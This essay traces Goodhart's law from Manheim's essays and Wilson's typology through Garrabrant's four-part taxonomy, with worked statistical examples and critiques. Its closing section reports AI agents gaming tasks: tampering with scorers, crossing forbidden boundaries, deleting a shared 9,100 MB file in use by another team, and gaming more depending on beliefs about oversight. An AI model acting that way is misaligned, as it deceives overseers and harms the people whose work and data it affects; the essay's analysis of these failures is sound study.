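For organisations, Manheim turned to the political scientist James Q. Wilson, whose book *Bureaucracy* sorts government agencies by two questions. Can managers observe what their staff do, and can they observe the results? Wilson's examples include these:

| | Managers can see the results | Managers cannot see the results |
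|---|---|---|
| **Managers can see the work** | Tax collection | An army in peacetime |
| **Managers cannot see the work** | Forest rangers | Schools |

A metric will be inexact if the results it measures are hard to observe, and managers struggle to reward the right actions if the work itself is hard to observe. Schools have both problems, which Manheim says is why education was so easy to criticize in June. Identifying these problems is more useful than making a claim about all metrics because it helps predict which ones will do badly. Sales, for example, are easy to count, and Manheim thinks a company can align them with its goal fairly well by paying commission on profit. Even then, the sales staff may promise features that the engineers can't deliver at the price.

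Wilson's partial remedy is a sense of mission, a shared understanding of what the organisation is for. Staff who have it will act as the head would in their place, even where no metric applies. Manheim adds that everyone should gain from advancing the mission, so that colleagues don't fight over fixed rewards. He recommends using it alongside metrics and admits that it cannot make a complicated task simple. He gives no evidence of how well it works. Doctors presumably share a mission to help patients, yet the doctors in Holly Balcom's pay scheme gamed their scores for small sums.

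### When maximizing a proxy does harm

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines when pursuing a proxy makes things worse. He uses a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several features, each with a lowest possible level, and resources are limited. True value can depend on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Maximizing the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest level, because any resources used to keep one higher could raise the proxy instead.

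This is bad only if the omitted features matter enough. In Neth's example, value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best attainable result is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A planner who maximizes happiness alone gets about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is worse than doing nothing if the world began with 3 of each, a total of 6, but better if it began with 2 of each, a total of 4.

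Neth calls the condition for harm Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every attainable state that reduces it to the minimum is worse than the present one. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best attainable states keep some omitted feature above its minimum. Under this condition the planner will miss the best result, but may not leave anybody worse off than before. Starting from 2 of each, the planner can raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty, for a total of 6, and does damage only by going further. Neth's results describe where maximization ends, not how soon it gets there. He also leaves out people who respond strategically, so the model shows that a proxy can fail even without the gaming that Manheim emphasises.

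Dan Davies, who writes about economics and management, thinks the popular wording of Goodhart's law is wrong. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, Davies (2026) points out that Goodhart advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which began modern inflation targeting, so he can hardly have opposed targets in general. Davies holds that the law applies to proxies, not to direct measures of what somebody wants. If a vaccination programme aims to reduce smallpox cases, for example, the number of cases remains a good measure of smallpox. In an earlier post, *goodhart as epistemologist*, he wrote that opposing all targets comes close to opposing any feedback from results to decisions.

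One of his readers replied that nobody can count smallpox cases, only the cases that doctors detect or report, and that officials could reduce those by testing less. This weakens the distinction, because almost every figure is indirect to some degree. The reader also mentioned a practical precaution. Because a central bank is responsible for inflation, it would be unwise to let it compile the inflation statistics too.

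Cedric Chin, who runs the business site Commoncog, complains that the law describes a problem without helping anybody solve it. He prefers a list of three responses to pressure to meet a target, which he traces to writers on quality control such as W. Edwards Deming and Donald Wheeler. As Changelog's *Goodhart's Law isn't as useful as you might think* quotes him, people can improve the system, distort the system, or distort the data. In the call centre, a worker could learn to solve problems faster, hang up on difficult callers, or record calls that never took place. A reader called satisfice, in a discussion by yarg and satisfice (2024), objected that people can also challenge the target or the whole idea of paying by metrics. Even so, managers can make improvement easier and distortion harder, and the result depends on which is easier. Manheim overlooks this when he claims that failure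 is inevitable. On Commoncog's forum, Chin described one way Amazon's managers can check that a metric still works, which is to push it for a few weeks and see whether the result they care about also moves.

### Manheim's remedies and what they cost

Manheim discussed possible solutions on Rationally Speaking in September 2019. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (*Patterns*, 2023), he wrote that the failures of badly designed metrics do not imply that metrics are "doomed to eventually fail". He still expected people to exploit poor metrics, but he now treated metric design as an engineering problem with trade-offs. The drawbacks he lists are mostly his own judgements, which he supports with examples rather than trials of the remedies.

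**Several metrics.** If reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's measured results, science, art and physical education count for nothing. Even a rough measure of time spent on art would reduce the pressure to cut it. But with more measures, staff may no longer know what to concentrate on, and the designer has to work out how people could game each new one. More measures also don't help if they share a weakness. Testing more subjects doesn't stop pupils from cheating, and it takes up more class time.

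A company can weaken an incentive by paying a bonus for reaching a sales figure instead of rewarding every extra sale, so that staff have less reason to pester customers or steal credit from one another. This corresponds to stopping early in Neth's example. But people may relax once they reach the figure, and those just below it may still cheat. A limit can also become a target. When regulators capped the hours that flight crews could work, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, and Manheim suggests that crews may have ended up more overworked than before.

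Programmers can rate each other's work, which discourages the fast but sloppy coding that a count of finished tasks would reward. But the ratings take time, and some people will flatter their colleagues or try to look busy. If one person's good rating lowers another's, programmers may also undermine each other.

Keeping a metric secret can make it harder to game. Pupils can't memorise the answers to an exam they haven't seen, but they can still study if they know the subject. Secrecy therefore works only when people understand the goal. It also becomes less effective over time, because people infer the metric from who gets rewarded. This makes it best suited to measures that managers use once and replace. People who know the metric may be tempted to leak it, and others may think the system unfair.

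An employer can announce several measures and set their weights at random afterwards, which makes it less profitable to game any one of them. But random weights reflect the employer's priorities less accurately than chosen ones, and staff may resent a bonus that depends partly on luck. They may also try less hard if they can't tell what their effort will earn.

Manheim also recommends sometimes abandoning the metric but keeping the measure. A company can use performance figures to identify struggling employees and people who could mentor them, rather than to award bonuses. Keeping the figures to that use is difficult. For example, schools in England began using a phonics check to identify children at risk of reading difficulties, but it soon became a way to grade their teachers.

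## From the essay to the 2018 classification of Goodhart effects

On 30 December 2017, a year and a half after Manheim's first essay, Scott Garrabrant posted *Goodhart Taxonomy* on the forum LessWrong. Garrabrant was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. He argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms, which he named regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The paper he and Manheim released in March 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, uses the same four.

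The classification is therefore Garrabrant's. Announcing the paper in MIRI's *New paper* (2018), he wrote that Manheim had "helped write up my taxonomy", and the paper's abstract also credits his earlier post. The seven references in the fourth version, from February 2019, include Garrabrant's post, Goodhart and Campbell, but neither of Manheim's Ribbonfarm essays. (Manheim did cite the September essay alongside the paper in later work on designing metrics.) Any case that the essays were a forerunner must rest on similarities between the texts.

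### States, a goal and a threshold

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a system that can be in many states. G(s) is how well state s serves the regulator's goal, and M(s) is the value of the metric in that state. The regulator chooses a threshold c and accepts only states where M(s) ≥ c. For example, an employer hiring typists wants people who type fast at work but can see only their scores on a typing test, so it sets a pass mark. Raising the mark applies more optimization pressure. A Goodhart effect occurs when this pressure destroys the statistical relationship between the metric and the goal.

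*Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates the four mechanisms with basketball:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing a high metric also means choosing a high error | Height helps, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player, who is 6 feet 3 |
| Extremal | The usual relationship fails at extreme values | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11, needed leg braces to walk |
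| Causal | Changing the metric does not change the goal | Somebody practises basketball in order to grow taller |
| Adversarial | Other people use the metric for goals of their own | Hopeful players lie about their height |

In the causal example the roles are reversed, because the person wants height and works on skill.

### When the only problem is noise

Candidates can hardly cheat on a typing test with new text, but luck still affects their scores. Suppose that speed G and luck X are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is M = G + X. Since G and X have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of any given score:

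E[G | M] = M/2

A score of 2 therefore predicts a speed of 1, and a score of 4 predicts a speed of 2. The score overstates the candidate's speed, more so at the top, but the employer should still prefer the candidate who scored 4. If the top 1% of scorers pass, their average speed will be about 1.9. The fastest 1% of candidates would average 2.7, so the employer misses some of the best typists but does far better than by hiring at random.

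An employer who knows the formula can halve the scores. Otherwise, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's. The employer can choose people by one test and use another to estimate how good they are. Candidates who scored 4 on the first test would average 2 on the second.

Manheim claimed, in his reply to Bill Gienke, that the gap between metric and goal will widen whatever analysis anybody does. In this example the gap does widen, from 1 to 2, although nobody games the test and the employer understands it perfectly. But the goal keeps improving as well. Garrabrant calls regressional failure the most benign of the four kinds and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever proxy and goal are not exactly the same. Manheim later wrote in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that the problem is in some forms "unavoidable due to the nature of metrics",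 and regressional failure fits that description best. So his claim in June that metrics inevitably fail holds for the mildest kind of failure.

Neither of Manheim's essays has a case like the typing test, which doesn't depend on any of the problems he describes. In the June essay he blamed lost dimensions, ignored causes and reification, and in September he added agents with goals of their own.

### When a higher score makes things worse

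In an extremal failure, more pressure eventually damages the goal. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an abstract example in which metric and goal are correlated, but no possible state lies beyond a certain distance from the average. Suppose that both would be standard normals with a correlation of 0.8, except that only states with M² + G² ≤ 25 are possible:

| Metric | Average value of the goal |
|---|---|
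| 3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.6 |
| 4.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0 |

States with a metric near 5 are so rare that they barely affect the overall correlation. Somebody who looks at a few hundred states will probably never see one and will conclude that a higher metric is better, but somebody who searches through enough of them will find the state where the metric is 5 and the goal is no better than average. Garrabrant's example is sugar. Humans evolved to like it because, where it was scarce, it was correlated with nutrition and survival. People with unlimited access to sugar eat too much of it and become less healthy.

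Manheim and Garrabrant divide this type into two cases. In the first, the regulator's model was always too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve, but the error becomes serious only far from the original data. In the second, the system itself behaves differently beyond some point. Wadlow's height is an example of the second case, since it came from a pituitary disorder and not from whatever makes most tall people tall.

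The distinction between noise and extremes matters because their remedies conflict. If noise is the only problem, the regulator should take the option with the highest metric, but in the table above that option gives the worst of the four results. For extremes, Garrabrant suggests choosing a value that is high but not extreme, for example through quantilization, picking at random from the best few per cent of options. In the typing test, this would only make the employer hire slower typists.

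### Selecting and intervening

Garrabrant also gives a test for causal failure. The failure disappears when the regulator selects among existing cases instead of changing them. In the invented pair of statistics courses, the grade in 401 predicted the grade in 402 perfectly. The department will get students who do well in 402 if it admits only those with at least 65 in 401, but not if it raises everybody's 401 grade to at least 65. *Goodhart Taxonomy* makes the same point about choosing between algorithms by their results on test inputs, since choosing an algorithm does not affect how well it performs.

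Manheim's June essay on Ribbonfarm contrasted predicting grades with using them to change the system. Selecting students by grade falls between the two. A department that sets an entry requirement bases a decision on the grade, so the grade is a metric in his sense, but the department hasn't interfered with what causes what. His warning about causes therefore applies to fewer metrics than he suggested. But the requirement is safe only while students don't react to it. Once they know the cut-off, they have a reason to argue for higher marks.

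Garrabrant had trouble finding realistic causal failures. He wrote that most of the examples he could think of "sound obnoxious", such as eating caviar to become rich, and he had no good example from AI. Manheim already had a realistic example, the inflated 401 grade, which is a mistake a real department might well make. When Manheim and Garrabrant wrote the paper, they used altered grades and test-taking skills as examples. Both appear in the June essay but not in Garrabrant's post, so they are the clearest trace of the essay in the paper.

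### Agents with goals of their own

For the adversarial type, *Goodhart Taxonomy* assumes an agent whose goal is naturally opposed to the regulator's, because both depend on the same resources. The paper has a model in which the two goals are unrelated. With R for the regulator and A for the agent, Manheim and Garrabrant write:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

Both goals and X are independent of one another. For the regulator, X is an error in the metric, just like luck in the typing test. The same X also determines whether the agent's metric is any use. Where X is positive, a higher M_A tends to mean a higher G_A, and where X is negative, it tends to mean a lower one. The paper says that the agent's metric and goal have zero correlation to begin with. Their covariance is:

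Cov(G_A, M_A) = E[G_A² X] − E[G_A] E[G_A X] = E[X] Var(G_A)

If the agent's goal varies at all, this is zero only if X has a mean of zero, a condition the paper omits. If X averaged 1, for instance, the agent's metric would be informative from the start.

Suppose that the condition holds and that both goals and X are standard normals. At first, the agent can learn nothing useful from M_A. The regulator then selects states with a high M_R, which also tend to have a high X. Among states where M_R is 4, X averages 2, by the same arithmetic as before. In those states the covariance between the agent's goal and metric is 2 and their correlation is about 0.94, so the regulator's selection on M_R has made M_A useful to the agent.

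The regulator then pays for this. Take two states that have the same M_R of 4 and that are equally good for the agent:

| | G_R | X | M_R | G_A | M_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| State 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

An agent who chooses by M_A picks the second state. The regulator loses a point, the agent gains nothing, and the regulator's metric doesn't change.

This is close to Manheim's point on Ribbonfarm in September 2016 that agents' choices can bias a metric even if the agents don't oppose the larger goal. In the model too, the goals do not conflict, but a relationship that is absent over all states appears in the selected ones. The paper also shares the September essay's vocabulary of a metric, a goal, a regulator and agents, while Garrabrant's post has a proxy U and a true goal V. Judging from the wording, it seems likely that Manheim contributed much of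 this part.

Manheim and Garrabrant also distinguish several ways agents cause trouble. In the case they name after Campbell, the agents already have their own goals and adapt to a metric they know the regulator will use. In the cobra effect, the regulator creates the motive by offering an incentive. The name comes from a story told by the economist Horst Siebert, in which a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed the snakes.

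### What the paper leaves out of the essays

The paper keeps Manheim's distinction between a measure and a metric, but in a footnote. Its model leaves out reification, since selecting by the metric M has the same consequences whether or not anybody mistakes M for the goal G. This makes the explanation simpler, but it leaves out the essay's explanation of why a school might not notice the gap between M and G.

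The model also excludes unclear goals, because G has a definite value in every state. This makes Manheim's story about Twitter hard to express. G could stand for how many people read his work, but he settled on that goal only after looking at the figures. The model also gives the goal a single dimension. In June, Manheim had complained that one number could not represent what several people want, and a regulator with the function G must already have solved that problem.

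These omissions are reasonable in a paper about statistical mechanisms. But they mean the September essay is more than an early draft of that paper, because the classification does not cover the problem the essay is named for, a precise metric crowding out a vague goal.

### Is "regressional" Goodhart, and is "adversarial" one thing?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a later forum post, raises three objections. Its writer holds most firmly to the objection that regressional failure isn't what Goodhart's law is about. If taller people are better at basketball on average, and this remains true among very tall people, then height was an imperfect measure before anybody selected on it and is no worse afterwards. The writer would reserve the name "Goodhart's law" for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation always brings, but concedes that people may underestimate how large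 this error is for the best candidates.

The typing test mostly supports the critic. The correlation between score and speed falls from 0.71 to about 0.30 among the top 1% of scores because those scores are so similar. The rule for predicting speed, half the score, is exactly as accurate as before. Regressional failure is worth teaching because an employer who knows about it will avoid being disappointed by new staff, but the case fits the paper's own definition of a Goodhart effect poorly.

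The critic also finds the adversarial type too broad, and proposes dividing it by how an agent's incentives can be wrong. The incentive may reward the wrong final result, or it may reward the right result but push people the wrong way as they approach it. Suppose a country taxes a person's whole income at 10% if it is $50,000 or less, and at 15% if it is more. Somebody who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, and somebody who earns a dollar more keeps about $42,500, so people near the limit have a reason to earn less. The critic's other example is a simulated agent learning to cross a room. Most of its rewards were negative, and walking out of bounds ended the session without a penalty, so it learned to leave as quickly as possible.

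The post also discusses whether false reports deserve their own category. Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, paid executives bonuses for higher reported earnings. The executives inflated the earnings statements and also made decisions that raised short-term earnings at the expense of later profits. Cedric Chin's list would class the first as distorting the data and the second as distorting the system. The 2018 classification puts both under "adversarial".

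The remaining objection is that three of the types are statistical while the fourth is about agents, which makes it hard to show that they don't overlap. The critic has since accepted this as probably the best anybody can do, but suggests that somebody sort a collection of known cases into the four types. Examples of the kind Manheim used show that they do overlap:

| Example | Type |
|---|---|
| A department inflates the grades in 401 | Causal |
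| Manheim adds screenshots to his tweets and loses readers | Causal |
| A teacher drills test technique to earn a bonus | Adversarial and causal |
| A bank looks for bonds with better ratings than they deserve | Adversarial and regressional |

The teacher raises scores by means other than improving learning, much as the department does. The bank picks the bonds with the largest rating errors in its favour.

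Manheim's reply below *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* largely accepted this. He said the paper had been clear that the adversarial type was less well understood and needed more work. He had since written another paper arguing that failures involving several agents are all single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. He added that they don't all involve a principal and an agent, since in some cases people exhaust a shared resource and in others one agent corrupts another directly. He admitted that he had been "less successful than I hoped" at clearing up the confusion. He didn't directly answer whether regressional failure belongs under Goodhart's law, but referred the critic to his other writing.

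If Manheim is right about this, "adversarial" describes who causes a failure and why, while the other three types describe how the metric diverges from the goal. Knowing who caused a failure and why is still useful, because the remedy depends on it.

### Optimization by AI

Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that Goodhart effects matter more as more power goes into optimizing the proxy, which makes them especially critical for AI. This is plausible, since a stronger optimizer can search more states and find more ways to raise a metric without serving the goal. AI agents do exploit flawed metrics. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the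 highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Since GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models, greater capability evidently doesn't have to mean more cheating. These rates also don't identify which of the four mechanisms is responsible. Faisal explains that the test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing forbidden boundaries. One agent, told to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. It may have pursued a crude metric without understanding what the space was for, or known and not cared. Researchers can tell such explanations apart only by changing the conditions. For example, *why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and about how capable the grader was.
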